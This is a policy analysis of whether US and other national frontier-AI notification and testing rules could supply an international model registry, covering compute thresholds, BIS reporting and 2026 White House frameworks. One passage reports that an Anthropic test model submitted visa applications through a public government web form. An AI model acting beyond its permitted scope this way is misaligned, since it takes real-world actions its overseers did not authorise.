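# Could national frontier-AI notification duties feed an international registry?

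## What an international registry of frontier models would need

A frontier AI model is one of the largest and most capable AI models of its day. The United States, the European Union, China, South Korea and three US states have adopted rules requiring developers to tell a public authority about such models, though not all of these rules are still in force. No international body keeps a list of these models. Whether national filings could supply one depends on which models each rule covers, what developers must report, which authority receives the reports, and whether that authority may share them abroad. A registry here means a list that an authority maintains, with one record for each model or training run.

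### Models, training runs and FLOP

A frontier AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, the developer's computers process huge amounts of text, images and other data, gradually adjusting the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a frontier run takes months and occupies a large share of a company's computing power. He uses "frontier" only for general-purpose models that are the largest yet and that may threaten national security. He thought international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two such runs a year. An international registry would then gain five to twenty records a year, though a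 low threshold for registration would add more.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, not its speed. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about two months on twenty thousand such chips working together without a pause. A run on this scale therefore takes place in one or more physical data centres, and somebody pays a large electricity bill for it.

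A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The two that matter most are 10^25 FLOP in EU law and 10^26 FLOP in California law. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. By that estimate, GPT-4 is above the EU threshold but below California's, so a tenfold difference between thresholds can determine whether a duty applies to a model.

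Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Capabilities become known only after training, sometimes only once the public is using the model. Belfield grants that regulating by capability and risk would be more direct, and treats compute as a proxy for both. Compute becomes a worse proxy if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it, and he concedes that his own proposals would then lose much of their point.

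### Telling an authority, publishing, and asking permission

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about a model, a training run or an incident. If a company only publishes a safety report on its website, no official has to receive, check or keep it, and the company will leave out whatever it regards as a trade secret. An international registry may copy public reports without asking permission, but the information that only a government can demand tends to be supplied in confidence.

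A licence goes further than notification or registration because the developer must wait for the authority's approval. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) illustrates the difference between registration and licensing with examples from other fields. Companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register with the state, while lawyers, insurers and hospitals need a licence. The paper proposes registration for AI and leaves licensing for later, if it proves necessary at all, but calls registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing.

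That last remark helps explain why developers may be wary of even a registry that requires very little of them. Belfield describes the same progression in more detail. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment with the notice, and in time perhaps wait for approval, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already require.

### Three designs for a registry

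Hadfield and her co-authors complained that policymakers in 2023 knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about their generative models. They proposed that each country create a registry of models above a size and capability threshold set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security might hold the records.

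The plan relies on customers for enforcement. It would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so every business buying access would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. The plan does not provide for one government to show its records to another. One purpose of the registry was to help enforce export controls, and an office with that job may be reluctant to send technical details abroad.

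A longer version followed a year later. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, kept the national registry, the confidentiality and the check by customers, and added fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. It would be wrong to count this as independent support, since Hadfield is one of the four authors and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the paper. But it is far more specific. Developers would register a model before public deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would cover:

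- the organisation, and whether it releases the model openly
- parameters, training compute and a high-level description of the architecture
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- the hardware, and the security protecting the model
- the model's functions, the developer's test results, and how it monitors the model after release

McKernon and colleagues also wanted the national registries to be "interoperable" and to follow international standards, mainly to spare developers and officials duplicate work. They add that a registry could speed the exchange of information across borders in an emergency. One of the systems they cite from other industries, the EU's REACH regulation, already operates across countries. It requires companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. A compute threshold would work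 in much the same way, with a quantity triggering a filing to a common office. However, REACH rests on EU law that binds every member state, and no comparable law exists for an AI registry that includes the United States, the EU and China. A common format also would not give officials in one country the right to send records to another.

The registry could also omit models that companies train and use only internally, if the notification duty applies only at public deployment.

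Belfield's proposal would apply earlier, before the training run, and would extend to an international agency. Companies would notify their government of planned runs, describe their physical and digital security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and submit the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then harmonise these national regimes, monitor compliance, and promote research and shared access. States would have a reason to join because advanced chips would go only to countries with a certified regime.

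The only registry he names is one of advanced chips, each with its own identifier, and he does not propose a central list of models. But the agency could hardly work without model records, because one of its checks would be whether a company had notified the relevant government of a model before releasing it. He also expects national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, to want to tell one another things like "Company X told us that they intend to begin training on the 1st September", which includes both a developer and a date.

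The information such an agency needs depends on what it inspects. Belfield contrasts his design with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions, much as the civil aviation body does. That organisation could do most of its work by reading laws and auditing regulators, but Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, so it would need records of individual training runs.

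Critics of the IAEA comparison have objected that states do not agree on the danger and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield's reply about intangibility seems to me the stronger one. Inspectors can observe the enormous amount of equipment and power that a training run takes, even if the finished model is intangible. He was more hopeful about agreement among states than events have justified. When he wrote, a 2023 US executive order still provided for reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

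### What leaders, companies and scientists asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president published it with 22 first signatories, including the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister and the president of the European Commission. The call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

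The leaders did not ask for a registry of models, but an institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold would need a way to learn that it had. Their call is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the names on 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026), and a registry without American or Chinese models would contain few frontier models.

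OpenAI proposed common international standards the same month. The company argued that countries will struggle to compare risks if they define and report incidents differently, as the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit reported. It suggested shared severity levels and reporting thresholds, with AI safety institutes doing the technical work. Each government would decide whether and how to write the standards into its own law, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). OpenAI ruled out using the framework for licensing or mandatory pre-release review. It did not propose a list of models, but any registry would need common definitions, and OpenAI, a leading developer, was offering to help write them.

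Later in the autumn, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further on thresholds, proposing that developers show adequate safeguards before they pass successive levels of capability. It names perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for these levels when combined with other tests. If governments adopted this approach, a registry that recorded only compute would not show which levels a model had passed.

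On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually open it to the public, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported. This registry would list incidents rather than models, so it would grow only when something went wrong and somebody reported it. An official could not learn from it that a new model exists, or how many similar models have run without trouble. A registry of models would still complement it, because an incident report is more useful when the reader can look up the model involved.

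*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in the journal Just Security in November, argues for constraints on development and deployment that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". A report that a developer has complied with a constraint differs from both a model record and an incident report, but an auditor would first have to know which models the constraint applies to.

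### The registry record and the six tests

None of the autumn proposals settles what an entry in a list of models should contain. From here on, "registry record" means the seven fields below. They are a minimum, based on what the three earlier designs share and what an office in another country would need to act.

| Field | What it holds | Why a common list needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and home country of the company | Subsidiaries of one company may file in different countries |
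| Model identity | Name and version, ideally a unique number | One model may go by two names in two places |
| Training compute | Total in FLOP, and how the developer counted it | Totals reached by different methods do not compare |
| Dates | Start and end of training; first deployment | An official can tell a planned run from a finished one |
| Location of the computing | Country and, if possible, data centre | The host government is the one that can inspect |
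| Risk-assessment results | What the developer tested for and found | Size alone says little about danger |
| Contact | A person or office obliged to answer | Someone abroad can ask a follow-up question |

The record omits much of what McKernon and colleagues would collect, notably the architecture and the training data. These are among the details companies guard most closely, and the more fields the record has, the less likely every country is to collect them all already. The record adds location, which matters more to an international body than to a national one that already knows where its own data centres are.

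Six tests show how much of what the registry needs a national scheme could supply, and some matter more than others. A scheme that collects only four of the seven fields is still useful, since officials might fill in the rest from public reports. But if a scheme forbids its officials to share anything, it supplies nothing, however complete its files are.

1. Trigger: which models or events bring the duty into play? A compute threshold, a revenue figure, a capability test and a public launch will each pick out a different set of models.
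2. Timing: does the developer file before training, before deployment, or only after something has gone wrong?
3. Recipient: does the filing reach a public authority, and one that could deal with a foreign counterpart? A report on a company website has no recipient in this sense.
4. Content: how many of the seven fields must the developer fill in, and in what form?
5. Permission to share: may the authority lawfully pass the filing to another government or an international body, under its confidentiality law or with the developer's consent? Governments can also change their minds about such exchanges. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on US companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, as CNA reported; the block concerned access to models and not filings, but a registry would depend on the same kind of political consent.
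6. Durability: who can end the duty, and how quickly? A president can revoke an executive order alone and in a day, whereas a statute normally needs a vote of the legislature, and in the United States a federal law can displace a state's.

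## United States: Defense Production Act reporting, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models, including planned training runs. No other US scheme has included reporting on training runs before they begin. When President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, Commerce had surveyed the companies and proposed a permanent regulation, but had not adopted the regulation.

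### Who had to report, and what

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports from companies developing the most capable models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

The order called such a model a "dual-use foundation model", defined as one trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many fields. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. Such tasks included helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

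A company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

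The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

A computing cluster is a group of machines linked by a network fast enough for them to work together on one training run. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty would apply to a cloud company that rented out machines and trained no models of its own.

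Because this definition rests on capability, developers also needed numerical thresholds they could apply in advance. Commerce was to set these after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later adopted. The count included both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the duty by switching between them.

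For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Section 4.2 gives no reason for this, but presumably a specialised biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. The interim condition covered any model above the threshold, even though a specialised biological model hardly fits a definition that begins with "broad data".

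Under the interim condition, a cluster had to be reported if it was in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. That speed requires about a hundred thousand chips performing 10^15 operations a second each. At full theoretical speed, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A fifth as many chips could finish it in about two months, but their owner would not have had to report the cluster. The developer would still have had to report any run above 10^26 operations, but officials could not have relied on cluster reports to catch every developer who failed to do so.

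In a separate part of section 4.2, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report would at least identify the person and state that the training run took place. This part relied on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act. It could have given a registry some records of developers outside the United States, including those whose own governments collected no such records.

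### Why the government used an industrial-base statute

A federal agency normally needs a law passed by Congress to make private companies report to it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand information and reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, and expressly covers studies of what industry can produce. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it and also runs export controls.

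BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including a 1994 survey of artificial intelligence, according to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024). Continuous reporting on frontier models was a new use, and BIS had to explain how a test for self-replication related to the supply of military goods.

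In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more powerful ones to stay competitive. It said officials had to know how many US companies could supply such models, in case the government needed to stimulate production. They also had to know how companies trained and tested the models, because an unreliable one could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and how companies secured them, because an enemy might disable or manipulate them. BIS added that adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and that results of dangerous-capability tests would help officials decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counter that threat.

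The argument is weaker for safety tests than for supplier counts, which are ordinary industrial-base work. A test of whether a model can help a terrorist obtain a pathogen is poor evidence of industrial capacity. In its public statement on the rule, BIS put safety first. It wanted models to meet strict reliability standards, withstand cyberattacks and carry a limited risk of misuse, and it presented these goals as essential to national defence.

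Opponents attacked the order's legal basis from the start. Prominent Republican officials called it unlawful, as Bullock recounts, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, later objected that an emergency statute should not serve peacetime purposes with no direct link to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had already raised a similar concern when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, complaining that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

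Bullock grants that the critics may have a valid policy argument but thinks they are wrong on the law. Nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion, and Congress has expanded the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking takeovers that would have given Chinese companies stakes in US semiconductor firms. Neither use involved a survey, so these examples support a broad reading of the Act better than a broad reading of section 705. On section 705, Bullock can cite Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that the authority was clear and strong but predicted that using it on AI companies would cause controversy.

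Probably only a company required to report could have sued. None of the leading developers that commented on the proposed rule objected to mandatory reporting in principle, so Bullock thought a challenge unlikely. The revocation then left those developers little reason to sue, and the legal question remains open.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. On the 88th day, 26 January 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It did not need to write a new regulation first because Part 702 of its existing regulations, which covers industrial surveys, already required recipients to answer.

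Under the text of part 702 that BIS supplies to survey recipients, a company may not refuse to answer because of a private non-disclosure agreement. If a company does not answer, BIS may issue a subpoena, and the government may ask a federal court to enforce it. A wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. BIS may excuse companies that have no physical presence in the United States or for which answering would be impractical.

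Under a survey-based system, a company does not have to report anything until it receives a survey. BIS could survey only the developers it already knew about, so a registry built from their answers would have missed any others. The registry would also have gone out of date quickly, because the January survey was a one-time exercise, even though the order called for ongoing information.

### How the proposed rule would have worked

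On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a new section 702.7, which would require "covered U.S. persons" to report every quarter without being asked. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under US law, along with their foreign branches. They would have to report if they carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

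Suppose that the rule had been in force in spring 2025 and that a company planned to start such a run in August.

1. By 15 April the company would email BIS a notice of everything reportable that it planned up to 15 October.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them all.
3. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, BIS would send them back. The company would have 14 days to submit a revised version, and another 14 each time that BIS found something still missing.
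4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for longer.
5. By 15 July the company would send its next notice and report the August run again. Further notices would follow on 15 October and 15 January.
6. Once it had nothing more to report, it would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. It could then stop until it planned another large run or cluster.

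Because notices came every three months and covered the next six months, BIS would normally hear of a planned run twice before it began. But if a company decided in late April to start training in May, its first notice would arrive in July, when the run might be well advanced.

A company's first email had only to identify the planned activity. BIS would then send questions, and the company's answers had to cover the subjects listed in the order: training and its security, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other information bearing on safety or national security. BIS said that its questions "may not be limited to" these subjects, so it could change the questions as the technology changed, without a new rule, but companies could not know in advance everything they would have to disclose.

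The BIS proposal also counted multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations, even when a chip did both in one step. It defined "training" to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further adjustment of its parameters. But the threshold applied to a training run, and the text did not explain whether a developer should add together separate runs on the same model, so a company that trained in stages might have reached a different total from the one BIS expected. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models above the lower threshold.

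BIS changed the definition of a cluster in two ways. It raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so linked machines in several buildings could count as one cluster. The second change matters for a registry because a developer might otherwise split a cluster across several sites and report none of them.

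The proposal contained no penalty clause. Bullock describes the rule as enforceable by civil and criminal penalties, presumably those already in part 702. Those penalties would cover BIS's follow-up questions, but part 702 punishes failure to answer a request from BIS, and companies would have had to send the quarterly notices without a request. It is uncertain whether a court would have punished a company for not sending one. The $10,000 fine would have meant little to a company that could afford such a training run, though the threat of prison might have worried its executives.

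BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. The range is surprisingly wide, since BIS had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. Perhaps BIS kept it wide to avoid revealing what companies had told it.

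### Comments on frequency and confidentiality

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called "extremely sensitive".

According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times. It also asked for more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. Reporting twice a year would have removed the overlap between notices, so BIS would have heard of a planned run once instead of twice. A run that a company decided on just after filing could have gone unreported for almost six months.

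OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Standard questions would have suited a registry, since officials can compare companies' answers only if the questions are the same. OpenAI also wanted BIS to use the information solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, a phrase from the order. If BIS had accepted that limit, it would have had to argue that sending a record abroad served this purpose.

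The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Such a channel could have alerted BIS to a training run that a developer had not declared, which neither the company's own notices nor the cluster reports would reliably do.

### Revocation, and what became of the rule

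Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148. Comments on the proposed rule had closed 101 days earlier, but BIS had not issued a final version, so companies never had to send a quarterly notice.

It is less clear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal. Eight months after the revocation, the proposal still appeared under "Final Rule Stage" in Commerce's spring 2025 agenda of pending regulations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weak evidence that Commerce meant to finish the rule, because agencies carry old entries from one agenda to the next. A law firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade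 Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the proposal among active, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. But the summary covers only regulations that affect international trade, so Commerce may have listed the proposal elsewhere or dropped it without comment.

BIS had not put it into force by July 2026. That month the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, showed part 702 ending at section 702.6, with no section 702.7.

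BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the January survey, but it did not state how many companies had answered or disclose their answers. The revocation of Biden's order did not make those answers public, because their confidentiality comes from the Defense Production Act and part 702, which predate the order and did not depend on it.

### What a registry could have taken from it

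The proposed rule did well on the first test, the trigger, because it covered any training run above the threshold, including runs for models that a company meant to use only internally. However, BIS wrote in 2024 that the threshold was above the level of all or virtually all models then in use, so the list would have been almost empty at first and would have grown as developers scaled up. Foreign companies training abroad would not have appeared on it.

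The timing, with notice before training and test results later, was close to what Belfield proposed for his international agency. BIS was also a suitable recipient in one respect, because it already discusses export controls with foreign governments. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS described some of its 2025 controls as the product of "extensive discussions with international partners". But those discussions concern keeping technology away from rivals, and the officials involved might not want to share model records with a body that included China.

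The contents would have been uneven. The table compares the seven fields of the registry record with the notice and the question topics in the proposed rule.

| Field | What BIS would have received |
|---|---|
| Developer | The name of the company filing the notice |
| Model identity | Not a listed topic; a planned model may not have a name yet |
| Training compute | Confirmation that the run exceeds 10^26 operations, but not necessarily the total |
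| Dates | The six-month period of the planned run; no listed question on deployment |
| Location of the computing | Required by the order for clusters, but absent from the rule's list of topics |
| Risk-assessment results | Red-team results, once the model exists |
| Contact | The sender of the quarterly email |

BIS could have asked for all the missing information, because it had left its questions open-ended. Linking the records might have been harder. If a developer rented its computing power, the cloud company would report the cluster and the developer would report the training run, but the proposal included no shared identifier or other way to match the two filings.

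Legal limits on disclosure were a more serious obstacle. Under part 702, BIS may not disclose a company's answers unless the Under Secretary who heads it decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can be fined or imprisoned.

The scheme's main weakness was that it depended on an order that would last only as long as a president supported it. Part 702 still allows BIS to send surveys while the Defense Production Act remains in force. A later administration could therefore ask developers about planned training runs again, but requiring quarterly reports would take a new rule.

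## United States: the voluntary federal framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Biden's order had required reports on training runs above a public compute threshold. Trump's order instead invited developers to let the government test their models, and told officials to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. In October a White House task force also demanded reports of security incidents, though it is unclear what law would require companies to comply.

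### The order of 2 June 2026

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models as the government vets drugs, according to an article in Just Security. Trump pulled a draft of the order hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The final version gives the government at most 30 days with a model before its release. Earlier drafts reportedly gave it 90, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

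Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the procedure, which has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, possibly one still under development, is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, consults other officials and decides whether to designate the model.
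3. The developer gives the government access to a designated model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

A developer may decline to take part in any of this. Under the section's final clause, nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer one day and still meet the terms. But the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so officials may see it well over a month before the public does.

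The order defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold that officials were to set, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress in July. Developers cannot run the classified benchmark themselves, so the law firm Latham & Watkins expected that they would have to ask the government whether a model qualifies. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), noted that they would be asking an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

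The benchmark is also narrower than Biden's definition, which covered biological weapons and evasion of human control as well as hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at attacking software would not qualify under Trump's order.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

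The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner listed some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is unclear whether the White House has released the framework since.

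There is no public list of participants. The White House acknowledged discussing the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, but this does not show that either company joined. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper software. If so, the framework would give an international registry no information about Chinese or European models.

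The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot check for any of these problems while the framework is secret.

Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy. He thought the government had little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose was to give officials a head start on new cyber capabilities. A state would want to keep that advantage private. This seems a good reason to conceal the test questions and scores, but a poor one to conceal which companies should submit a model and when.

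### Whether developers can refuse

The best-documented case predates the final framework. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. It had also told officials who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes both events.

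Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, so OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, takes a similar view of the summer's events, saying that companies had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The Mondaq commentary, written for companies deciding whether to take part, also treats participation as practically required, given the risk of national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

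An article in Just Security argued that the order cites no statute that would let the administration impose a permit scheme, and that courts would quickly block one. The earlier Just Security article supported a government benchmark that could show when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, but argued that Trump had weakened the scheme by not making it binding.

Conner and the legal critics can both be right, because a company with no legal duty to submit a model may still submit it to avoid trouble. A court could block a formal permit requirement only if somebody sued, and a company that agrees to an informal request has little to sue over. But GPT-5.6 is one case, and OpenAI's compliance does not show what would have happened if it had refused.

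For a registry, informal pressure is a poor substitute for a notification duty. Officials may learn a great deal about a model that worries them, but they cannot be sure they will hear about the next one, and companies do not have to file the same information as one another.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government also tests models through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI predate the June order and give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

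The agreements therefore give NIST a model to test but no completed registration form. Testers can learn what the model can do by running it, which would help fill in the risk-assessment field of the registry record. They would also know the developer, the model's name and a contact at the company. NIST would have to ask separately for the total training compute, the dates of the training run and the location of the data centre, because testers could not work these out from the model's answers.

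CAISI may now do some of the testing under the June order. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the NSA shared that work with the Commerce Department's "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is presumably CAISI under a new name. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that Trump ordered agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Emergent's account needs some caution because it is a software company, not a news organisation.

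### The incident-reporting announcement of 9 October 2026

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October it announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It gave the statement exclusively to Axios, as Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them.

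The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) confirms the demand in one sentence. Neither account identifies a statute behind the demand, a deadline, or a definition of an incident. BIS could perhaps have given the demand legal force by sending companies a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, but there is no sign that it did.

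When developers were told to report, the government had also not settled who should receive the reports, and it had no common system for collecting them. Anthropic had notified the State Department, whose form its model had used, and had told the task force that the activity had stopped. The following week, Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and vice chair of the task force, was given the job of building a reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards).

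The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but there is no known time limit for notifying. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

By mid-November the task force had apparently softened its position from mandatory reporting without a penalty to voluntary reporting with limited liability. Emergent reported that it had urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials feared that the existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent is the only source for this change, and it describes a Thursday meeting but dates it to 14 November, a Saturday.

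The task force also discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. She noted that the law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December. Victims' reports would be hard to link to a registry record, since a hospital or bank under attack may not know which model the attacker used.

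In December the task force met the six companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI safety, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could produce useful evidence about risk, but the announced commitments do not include sending their findings to the government.

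### Applying the six tests

| Test | June framework | CAISI agreements | October announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classified test of cyber capability | A major new model from Anthropic or OpenAI | A security incident |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release | After the incident; no known deadline |
| Recipient | Federal agencies, with the NSA Director deciding on designation | NIST | Task force; permanent system in preparation |
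| Content | Access to the model; written fields unknown | Access to the model | No known standard form |
| Permission to share | Nondisclosure terms; effect on foreign governments unclear | Foreign sharing unclear | No known rule |
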